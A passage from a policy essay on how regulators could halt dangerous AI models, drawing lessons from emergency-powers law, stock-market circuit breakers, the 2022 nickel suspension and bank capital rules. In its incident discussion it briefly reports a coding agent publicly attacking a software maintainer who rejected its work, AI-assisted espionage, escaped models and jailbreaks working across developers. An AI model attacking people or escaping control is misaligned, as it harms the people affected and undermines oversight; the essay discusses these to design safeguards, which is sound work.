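The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Congress ended only one of them, the COVID-19 emergency, by a joint resolution in April 2023. The Preamble counted 48 still active in early 2026. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979. On August 26, Trump declared another emergency, over the security of the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). In September, he renewed the post-9/11 emergency for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*,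 2026).

The total somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, which Congress seems content to leave to the president. But the pace has risen. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* puts Trump's total at about 20 in just over five years. It also quotes Justice Robert Jackson's suspicion, from the Korean War, that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

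Six of the 91 declarations were made to keep export controls running after the statute behind them had expired. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, the Export Control Reform Act, which Lutnick relied on for the Anthropic letter. But the last of the six emergencies, declared in August 2001, was still in force in June 2026. The president only has to publish one notice a year to renew an emergency, so it can continue even after it has lost its original purpose.

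*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urges Congress to start tightening the rules. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises the plan, which Somin drew up with the legal scholar Joshua Braver, as short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer judicial review. Congressional approval is the most important change. The Act already sets an expiry date, but an emergency continues unless two-thirds of Congress votes against it. Emergencies should instead end by default unless Congress votes to approve them.

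### Evidence from other countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared emergency constitutions around the world. About nine in ten constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions, which differ in who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and what the government may then do.

A 2022 study of the misuse of emergency powers found that, after accounting for the severity of a natural disaster, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. This result was unexpected, and the study suggests that the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their own power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

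This is a correlation, and countries that give their executives sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt officials. International studies of these powers are also "extremely scarce", according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the two economists' later book. The finding still weakens the assumption that a more powerful official will handle a crisis better, as does the FAA's slowness over the 737 MAX.

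### Where the theory fits AI badly

Emergency-powers theory is mostly about governments that restrain whole populations, whereas an AI order directly binds a few companies. Ackerman demands rising majorities to renew emergency powers largely because each renewal keeps people in detention without the usual evidence, and he wants the innocent fully compensated afterwards. A developer that cannot sell a model for a month mainly loses money, which a government can repay. The June shutdown affected Anthropic's customers around the world, but they lost a service, not their liberty. Requiring 80 percent of Congress to vote to keep one product off the market would be disproportionate.

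In another way, the small number of targets makes abuse easier. A curfew burdens everyone, so everyone has a reason to ask whether it is still necessary. A government that halts one developer's model may please that developer's competitors, and few voters will notice. The political restraint that Posner and Vermeule rely on is therefore likely to be weaker for AI. This makes it more important that the threshold applies to every developer and that someone outside the agency checks whether a model has crossed it.

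Ackerman also assumes that support is strongest at the beginning. After a terrorist attack, a majority vote for emergency powers is almost certain, and the hard part is ending them. A well-timed AI order comes before the damage, when the public may have seen nothing and the evidence may be a classified test that the developer disputes. A vote in the first week could easily fail even if the danger was real, and an official who expected to lose it might wait until somebody got hurt. A tripwire partly solves this problem because the legislature votes on the general rule before any case arises.

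The most serious mismatch is in how the emergency ends. Riots and floods end, but a model that can write working cyberattacks today will still be able to write them next year, as will every copy of its weights. The danger may also spread while the order is in force, as other developers build models with the same ability. Ackerman's escalator would let about a fifth of the legislature end the halt after six months, even though the model would be as capable as before. Poland's constitution, as he describes it, is stricter still, limiting an emergency to 90 days plus one 60-day extension, whatever is happening. Ackerman warns that such a gap between law and reality encourages officials to break the law.

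But if a regulator may renew the halt for as long as the model remains capable, it could last as long as the Iran emergency. An AI order therefore needs a way to end even if the capability remains. It could end when the developer contains the danger, as Anthropic did with its new classifier, or when the legislature brings models of that kind under permanent rules, with the hearings and evidence that the emergency left no time for. The halt only provides time for that work, so a regulator asking to renew it should have to show that the work is under way.

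## What exchange circuit breakers have done since 1987

Stock exchanges have decades of experience with tripwires. Since 1988, American exchanges have had a rule, called a circuit breaker, that stops all trading for a set time when prices fall by a set amount. Nobody has to declare an emergency, and trading normally restarts without anyone's permission. The rule stopped the whole US market on one day in 1997 and on four days in March 2020, and regulators and exchanges have studied those days minute by minute. China's regulator withdrew its version of the rule after four trading days.

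### The crash of 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it had fallen 12.8 percent. President Reagan gave a task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady 60 days to find out what had happened.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced the initial decline to bad trade figures and a tax bill that threatened company takeovers. Automatic selling then made it much worse. Many large funds used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling more as prices fell, often through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. The strategy can protect one fund, but it fails when many funds try it at once and nobody wants to buy. On October 19, three portfolio insurers sold almost $2 billion of stock, plus futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.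 Other traders saw that more selling was coming and sold first.

By Tuesday, the trouble had spread to payments, and some clearinghouses, which collect what each trader owes and pass it on, were paying late. Amid rumours that firms had failed, lenders became nervous, and the Federal Reserve had to supply money and reassurance. Trading kept stopping anyway, without a plan. Exchanges suspended particular stocks, options and futures at different times, and the New York Stock Exchange's order system became overloaded, which broke the usual link between stock and futures prices.

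The task force based its case for circuit breakers on these stoppages. It argued that trading will stop in a violent enough market whether or not anyone has planned for it, and that planned halts are better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A pause would let firms settle their debts and check who was still solvent, and give buyers time to notice that prices had dropped. The task force conceded that a halt can trap investors and spoil their hedges. It also insisted that stocks, options and futures stop together, because traders move between them so easily that they form a single market.

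Much the same argument applies to AI, as the improvised order of June 2026 suggests.

### How the thresholds went stale

The exchanges set their first thresholds in points on the Dow. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. In October 1988, those falls were 12 and 19 percent of the index. But share prices rose for most of the following decade, so 250 points became a smaller percentage of the index. A government working group had expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near 12 and 20 percent, but the exchanges did not change them for more than eight years.

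*Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, covers the rest of the history up to 1998. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several large trading and investment firms, covers the period from then to the present rule.

| Approved | Thresholds | Fall needed at the time | Length of halt |
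|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 points | 12% and 19% | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| July 1996 | 250 and 400 points | 4.5% and 7% | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Percentages of the Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | 1 hour, 2 hours, rest of the day (varying with the time of day) |
| May 2012 | Percentages of the S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

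The 1997 thresholds were out of date by that autumn. On October 27, amid financial turmoil in Asia, the Dow reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 p.m., and trading halted until 3:06 p.m. The Dow had fallen only 4.54 percent, a drop it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. By 3:30 p.m. it was down 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt. That halt would have run past the normal 4 p.m. close, so the market shut for the day with the Dow down about 7 percent.

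This was a false alarm. Traders told SEC staff that the market had been orderly before the first halt, and most firms waited it out. The staff called that halt "benign but of little utility". The early close did more harm. One firm lost over $1 million on an options position it could no longer unwind, and the staff thought many more firms could have suffered severe losses if a large number of options had been expiring that day. On October 28, the Dow fell again at first but finished up 4.71 percent.

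Two days after the halts, senators asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets to study whether the circuit breakers had worked. The SEC testified in 1998 that markets "operate best when they are open" and that only very rare events justify a halt. In April of that year, the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and raised them to 10, 20 and 30 percent.

These thresholds turned out to be too high. In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow lost about 9 percent, most of it within minutes, and quickly rebounded. Some shares traded for a penny. The fall did not reach 10 percent, and a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading anyway, because that halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. The exchanges then chose the present thresholds, which the working group describes as splitting the difference.

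Switching to percentages stopped the thresholds from drifting, but the exchanges still had to work out which percentage was right. They learned this partly from a false alarm in 1997 and from 2010, when the breakers should have triggered but didn't.

### The present American rule

*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, describes the current rule. Each morning, a central data system calculates the levels that are 7, 13 and 20 percent below the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. From 9:30 a.m., it checks the index every second.

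If the index falls 7 percent, all US stock and options exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. Each stock then reopens with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and finds a price that matches them. If the index goes on to fall 13 percent, trading stops for another 15 minutes. These two halts can each happen only once a day. Neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, so the day can end normally. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market until the next trading day.

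After the Flash Crash, the exchanges introduced a separate safeguard for single stocks. Each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 percent either way for most large companies and wider for smaller or cheaper stocks. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

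These pauses worked badly on the morning of August 24, 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes how other safeguards had delayed the opening of many stocks in New York. Exchange-traded funds, which own baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves, opened anyway. Nearly half of the shares they owned were not yet trading, so nobody could be sure what the funds were worth. Their prices plunged and set off 1,278 halts in single securities, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. The S&P 500 fell only about 5 percent at its lowest, so the market-wide rule did not apply. Each safeguard made sense separately, but the delayed openings deprived traders of information they needed for the halts to work.

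The newest safeguard, a price limit on overnight trading, is explicitly temporary. Major US exchanges planned to begin overnight trading on Sunday, December 6, 2026, mainly for overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Fewer people trade at night, so prices can jump more easily. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) blocks overnight trades at prices more than about 20 percent away from the evening's reference prices. If a stock reaches that limit, the exchange that lists it may halt trading in it until morning, but the halt is not automatic. The exchanges must report on how the limits work and then propose a revised version.

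### Four halts in March 2020

The percentage thresholds had their first real test in early 2020, when COVID-19 spread and the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days within two weeks.

| Date | Start of 15-minute halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% down | 7.6% down |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% down | 9.5% down |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% down | 12% down |
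| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% down | 5.2% down |

On March 16, the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the stocks in the index had traded.

The halt procedure worked well, largely because the exchanges were already testing it four times a year. On each of the four days, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7 percent, and kept it open until everything was trading again. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

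The link between the stock and futures markets was the weak point, as in 1987. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement on the call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the minute or so this took. The options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades sent through after the halts began. Later that year, the Mercantile Exchange changed its overnight limit on futures from 5 percent to 7 percent to match the stock market. It also had futures reopen five minutes before stocks, so that stock traders would have a price to go by.

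It is less clear whether the halts calmed anyone. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to, because price swings subsided after trading resumed, but its report is inconsistent about how far. In the detailed analysis, swings settled at roughly the level of that turbulent spring, except in exchange-traded funds, which came close to the calm of January. In the conclusions, they settled at January's level, with no exception mentioned. The group also could not observe the same mornings without a halt, and many of its members had written or operated the rule they were judging.

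*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to supply the missing comparison with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. Immediately after trading reopened, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But the halts also increased trading and brought in buyers for the stocks that had fallen most. That supports Brady's idea that a pause helps buyers come forward, although trading conditions may be worse for a while afterward.

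### China's four trading days

After its market crashed in the summer of 2015, China adopted a circuit breaker that took effect on January 1, 2016. It was based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index moved 5 percent in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7 percent, the market closed for the day. HowStuffWorks' *What Causes Stock Market Trading to Halt?* gives the same thresholds.

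On Monday, January 4, the first trading day of the year, weak manufacturing figures helped push the index down 5 percent shortly after 1 p.m. Trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within about six minutes of reopening, the index was down 7 percent and the market closed. On Thursday, January 7, after the central bank had set a weaker exchange rate for the yuan, the index fell 5 percent in less than 15 minutes. It reached 7 percent only a minute or two after trading reopened, so investors were able to trade for only about 15 minutes that day.

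That evening, the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule itself, rather than just one use of it. Its spokesman said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the fall, but that some investors had rushed to trade before the market reached the threshold and that the rule had done more harm than good. The commission's chairman lost his job the following month.

Investors had reason to hurry. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and Chinese stocks had moved by 5 percent in a day many times during 2015. Anyone who did not sell in the minutes after the first halt might have had to wait until the next day.

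Besides the rule, investors had another reason to sell that week. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and investors feared that many more shares would come onto the market. Prices rose on January 8, the first day without the circuit breaker, but the index still fell by about a fifth over the month. On January 26 it closed about 6 percent down. Under the old rule, trading would have paused that day when the fall reached 5 percent, and the index might well have gone on to fall 7 percent. One day is weak evidence, but it fits the regulator's explanation.

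### The magnet effect

Economists call this rush the magnet effect. An index that is down 6 percent is always more likely to reach 7 percent than one that is down 3 percent. The magnet effect occurs only if having a threshold at 7 percent makes the index more likely to fall that far than it would be without one.

In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theory of how a rule intended to slow trading can speed it up. Suppose a fund has to sell a large block of shares by the end of the day and would rather spread the sales over the afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. If the market is close to a halt, waiting could leave the fund with unsold shares, so it sells everything now. The price falls further, which gives other funds in the same position even more reason to hurry.

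*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone must sell by a deadline. In their model, optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more stock than they could otherwise afford. This is safe only while they can sell as the price falls. During a closure they cannot sell, and a large enough fall in the stock's value could ruin them, so they have to pay off their loans before the market closes. To do that, they sell stock to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price.

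Because everyone can foresee this, the price starts to reflect what pessimists would pay as the threshold approaches, so bad news moves it further than it otherwise would. These bigger swings make a halt more likely. The effect is stronger when pessimists hold only a small share of the wealth, because prices in normal times then mostly reflect the optimists' view and have further to fall.

In 1997, SEC staff were able to compare two trading halts from the same day. They interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokerage firms and three large fund groups, and checked what the traders said against price data. The evidence on the first halt was mixed. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the threshold and then recovered by about 70, which would be unlikely if the threshold strongly pulled prices towards it. Trading volume did not surge before the halt either.

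Before the second halt, between 3:06 and 3:30 p.m., stocks in the S&P 500 fell by 0.10 percent a minute, compared with 0.03 percent before the first halt and 0.01 percent in the morning. Some traders seem to have switched to futures because they could sell them faster in the time left. Nearly all the firms told the staff that the second threshold had a strong magnet effect. The staff were more cautious, because the market was already volatile and the fall had not steadily accelerated as the market neared the threshold.

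In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China's experience and suggested raising the first American threshold from 7 percent back to 10. The MWCB Working Group rejected this after March 2020. On all four days that trading halted that month, the index fell past 7 percent but stopped short of 13, which suggested to the group that prices had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. The index also fell just over 6 percent on March 11 without reaching 7.

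The index's movement after a halt is weak evidence about a magnet effect, which would show up as unusual selling beforehand. The March 16 halt provides no evidence either way, because the market had been open for only a second. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, ran a better test using detailed records of trades and quotes from just before the halts. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading. That is good evidence against panic selling, but weaker evidence against the mechanism in Chen and his co-authors' model, in which prices can fall because willing buyers become scarce.

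The cases suggest that the magnet effect depends on how the rule is designed. It seems strongest when the next threshold is close and reaching it closes the market for the day. The gap between the two thresholds was about 2.6 percentage points in New York in October 1997 and two points in China. Under the current American rule, the second threshold is six points below the first and triggers only a 15-minute halt, while the threshold that closes the market is 13 points below the first. This pattern is plausible but not established, because it rests on only three early closures.

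### Nickel in London

The London Metal Exchange (LME), the world's main market for industrial metals, had no preset rule for closing its nickel market in March 2022. Its managers had to decide when trading had become disorderly and how to respond.

Nickel prices were rising after Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine. The Chinese company Tsingshan and others had large positions that lost money as the price rose, and faced demands for more collateral. In the early hours of March 8, the price roughly doubled to more than $100,000 a tonne. The London Metal Exchange suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. Around midday, it announced it was cancelling every nickel trade since midnight, worth about $12 billion. The market stayed closed until March 16.

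The LME argued that the price no longer had much to do with the supply of physical nickel. If the trades had stood, its members would have had to post almost $20 billion in collateral, and it expected several of them to default. But cancelling the trades wiped out the profits of everyone who had sold at the high prices. The hedge fund Elliott claimed $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street about $15 million.

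The High Court in London rejected both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The LME's rulebook gave it a broad power to cancel trades, and the judges accepted that in an emergency it could use that power without first consulting the firms that would lose out.

In March 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate systems and controls. Only fairly junior staff had been on duty overnight, and the exchange had not trained them to recognise a disorderly market or told them clearly when to wake their managers. The staff had also switched off the automatic price bands, which sped up the price rise. The LME has since introduced daily price limits.

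So the order survived in court even though the exchange had handled the emergency badly. The LME still lost a good deal of trust, and nickel trading remained thin for months. In Fallon's terms, the LME kept its legal legitimacy but lost much of its sociological legitimacy. The lawsuits were about the cancellation, which took money from one identifiable group and spared another, and not about the suspension, which delayed everyone.

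### Using the record for AI

An AI regulator could publish its rules in advance, as exchanges do. When trading halted in March 2020, every trader already knew what would trigger a halt and how long it would last, and the halt applied to all of them.

Short halts are also worth copying where the danger allows. The mistaken 30-minute halt in 1997 hurt almost nobody, but the early closure that followed left at least one firm with a large loss. A regulator unsure whether a model is dangerous could first pause new uses briefly and reserve a full shutdown for stronger evidence. If it used several thresholds, it would need to set those for severe measures far from those for mild ones, or developers might rush ahead as Chinese investors did.

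Automatic restart is harder to apply to AI development. A fifteen-minute halt can help a market because part of the problem is confusion, which fades as people get information. A dangerous capability doesn't fade with time, so it would be reckless to let an escaped model start running again because a timer had run out.

The exchanges have kept revising their rules after using them, and AI regulators should expect to do the same. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges were able to cancel the most absurd trades and write a better rule. But a regulator that misses an escaped model may not get a second attempt, so it would have to learn more from rehearsals, which the exchanges also hold.

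Exchange circuit breakers differ most from AI tripwires in what triggers them. The S&P 500 is a single public number, updated every second, and no trader can withhold it. Its records go back decades, so the MWCB Working Group could count the days since 1962 on which the index had fallen 7 percent at some point, and found 16. Evidence that an AI model is dangerous comes from occasional tests, often run by the developer, and experts can disagree about what a result means. No comparable history exists for working out how often a given threshold would be crossed. The official on duty would have to make a judgement much like the one the LME left to its night staff, and would need the training and authority they lacked.

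## Choosing the event that triggers action

AI development has no public number like the S&P 500 on which to base a tripwire, so drafters have to choose among events that differ in how early they happen and who can observe them.

| Trigger | What it detects | Earliest moment | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of a training run | Before the run starts | The developer and its cloud company |
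| Capability evaluation | What a model can do | During training | The developer and invited testers |
| Safeguard failure | A way past a model's protections | Once the safeguard is in use | The developer or outside researchers |
| Near miss | A weakness that almost caused harm | Before any harm | Whoever stumbles on it |
| Incident | Harm | After the harm begins | The victim, sometimes the developer |
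| Pattern across developers | Harm too scattered for one company to notice | Long after it begins | Auditors, journalists, intelligence agencies |
| Expert judgement | Dangers missing from any list | Any time | Experts with access to the evidence |

### What each trigger can catch

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10 trillion trillion operations. The developer can estimate this figure before training begins, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model will be able to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much compute and uses each unit three times as effectively, so the effective scale grows ninefold. A compute threshold would count only the threefold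 increase. Compute works better for deciding which models need testing. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice uses it this way, as one of several possible prompts for a new evaluation, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

A capability evaluation measures the danger more directly. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's report that year that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months and sped up its preparations. A warning threshold below the critical one is worth copying because it gives a regulator time to prepare. But test results can be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it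 could run, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available before such studies finish.

A safeguard's failure is easier to confirm, because someone else can repeat the attempt that got through. The developer may still be slow to notice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Outsiders sometimes find a gap first, as Amazon's researchers did in June. A failed safeguard matters only if the model behind it can do serious harm, so a sensible trigger would require both a dangerous capability and a repeatable way to reach it.

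An actual incident provides the strongest evidence but leaves the least time to act. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Victims often know less, as Hugging Face did during the July intrusion. Legal reporting deadlines don't help much in the first hours. Zhang and colleagues list two days under the EU Code for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 72 hours for safety incidents in New York. California requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under the New York deadline, a regulator might not hear about a Friday-night escape until Monday night.

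Near misses come earlier, but often nobody has to report them. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report such events, whereas international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. A near miss is a good reason to investigate and to warn other companies, but it will rarely justify a halt by itself.

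Some harm becomes visible only when someone compares several companies. A Russian network of more than 280 websites, known as Pravda, planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, audited ten major chatbots and found that they repeated the network's claims 33 percent of the time. There was no single model to halt, so a pattern like this usually calls for new rules. A jailbreak that works on every leading model would be an exception. It would call for an order covering every leading developer, because an order against one would send attackers to the next.

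Expert judgement can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, but it is the hardest trigger for outsiders to check. Outsiders met this problem in November 2026, when Anthropic declared, based on what it expected future models to do, that it had met one of its own thresholds.

### Company thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards if a model reached a given capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to follow the recommendations on its own, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried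 on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It had also found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". GovAI thinks that, on balance, admitting this is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow in practice.

The version in force since July has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase.

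On November 2, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and on November 10 it said it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a safety report dated a day earlier, the company wrote that its newest model had probably not met the threshold itself. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected pace. Zinner found no announcement outside the securities filing.

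Meeting the threshold does not automatically oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans more security research, fuller records of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It commits to delaying development in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build an equally capable model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models later that month.

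A regulator should not base a halt on a threshold that a developer set for itself, because other developers have set different ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set its comparable threshold at a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. If regulators enforced each company's own threshold, the same progress would halt Anthropic but not OpenAI. This would punish Anthropic for its caution and lead every developer's lawyers to recommend a vaguer policy.

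The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in one of them. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI blogger thezvi expects that if any leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Doing so may sometimes be sensible management, but a court could hardly treat a threshold that the developer can change or ignore as law.

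A company's threshold is more useful for alerting the regulator. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A legislature could also require a developer that believes it has met one of its own thresholds to promptly tell the regulator and hand over the evidence. The regulator could then apply the same public threshold to every developer.

### Testing triggers on real incidents

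Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered an alarm, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

Five incidents qualified for escalation: the Claude Code espionage, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a group of Russian influence campaigns, and the Pravda network. Two others, Moltbook and a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work, led to a milder alert. The remaining three did not meet the criteria. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged ricin plot in India. Israel's reported use of AI to choose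 targets was military. OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting did not make AI a cause of the attack.

The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role, but less reliably for harm that accumulates. At the peak, people were using Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, few of which would count as severe alone. The criteria identified this case because one of them lets assessors group incidents with a common cause. The result still depended heavily on judgement. The paper reports that the grouped harm passed the severity test, but also that it did not reach the required level in any single category.

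The exercise exposed two gaps in the data. Spotting a pattern across companies requires records from all of them, which the companies could agree to share. The Russian influence campaigns posed a harder problem because the developers' own systems would not have revealed them. Investigators found them through intelligence work, journalism and outside audits, so Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend arranging links in advance with the institutions that do this work. For most types of incident, though, developers see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it.

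The most useful proposal for a tripwire is a short list of events that call for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. The World Health Organization treats smallpox this way, requiring countries to report even one case. On the paper's reading, California's law counts a theft of weights as a critical incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage, by which time the thief could have made many copies.

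Ten incidents are a small sample, and the same people wrote the criteria and did the grading. The results are better evidence of where triggers fail than of how often these ones would work.

### Rules, standards and a duty to explain

The same study shows problems with both precise and open wording. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anyone can apply those thresholds once the facts are known, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users might meet neither. The EU's AI Act includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". That covers far more, but an official who needed to act quickly would first have to work out which obligations those were.

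One improvement is to use several modest thresholds instead of one enormous one. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance, for example, use the share of customers affected (more than 10 percent), the length of the disruption (more than 24 hours), the number of countries involved and the cost. But such figures still go out of date, as the exchanges' point thresholds did in the 1990s.

A hybrid would use a precise rule to determine when the oversight body must make a decision, and an open-ended standard to guide what it decides. Once the trigger is met, the body has to act within a fixed time or explain in writing why it has not. A regulator could then decline to halt a model that crossed the line harmlessly, as long as it gave its reasons by the deadline. Under this system, the FAA would have had to defend its delay in grounding the 737 MAX at the time. Officials may act just to avoid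 writing the explanation, or may write the same empty paragraph every time, so someone with the power to respond, such as a legislative committee or a court, has to read it.

### What bank regulators learned

American bank law has included a version of this hybrid since 1991. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators often let failing institutions stay open, which made the losses larger. Congress responded with "prompt corrective action", a system that sorts banks into tiers based on their capital, which absorbs losses before depositors do. The law uses several capital ratios, which the table simplifies.

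| Tier | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Further measures, such as a forced share sale or new managers |
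| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Closure or government control within 90 days, unless regulators document why another course is better |

Silicon Valley Bank never reached the lower capital tiers while it was open. At the end of 2022, its capital ratio was about 16 percent. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and California's banking regulator closed it the next day. The ratio did not reflect the danger because accounting rules let the bank value many of its bonds at roughly what it had paid for them. Interest rates had since risen, and those bonds were worth about $15 billion less, a loss nearly as large as the bank's equity.

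The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had described the weakness in 2011. It studied banks that failed after the 2008 financial crisis and found that every one that had gone through the tiers because of falling capital still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to bank size, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through the tiers. Capital usually falls only after other signs of trouble have appeared. Most regulators still valued the system because it helped them close banks in an orderly way and pushed other banks to raise money. The GAO urged regulators to consider additional triggers linked to unsafe practices, and in 2024, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, it asked Congress to consider requiring them.

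Giving supervisors more discretion would not have been enough at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review concluded that its supervisors had found some of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Its managers had also changed the assumptions in a model that showed too much interest-rate risk, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. An AI developer that measures its own progress towards a threshold could likewise change its assumptions to appear further from it.

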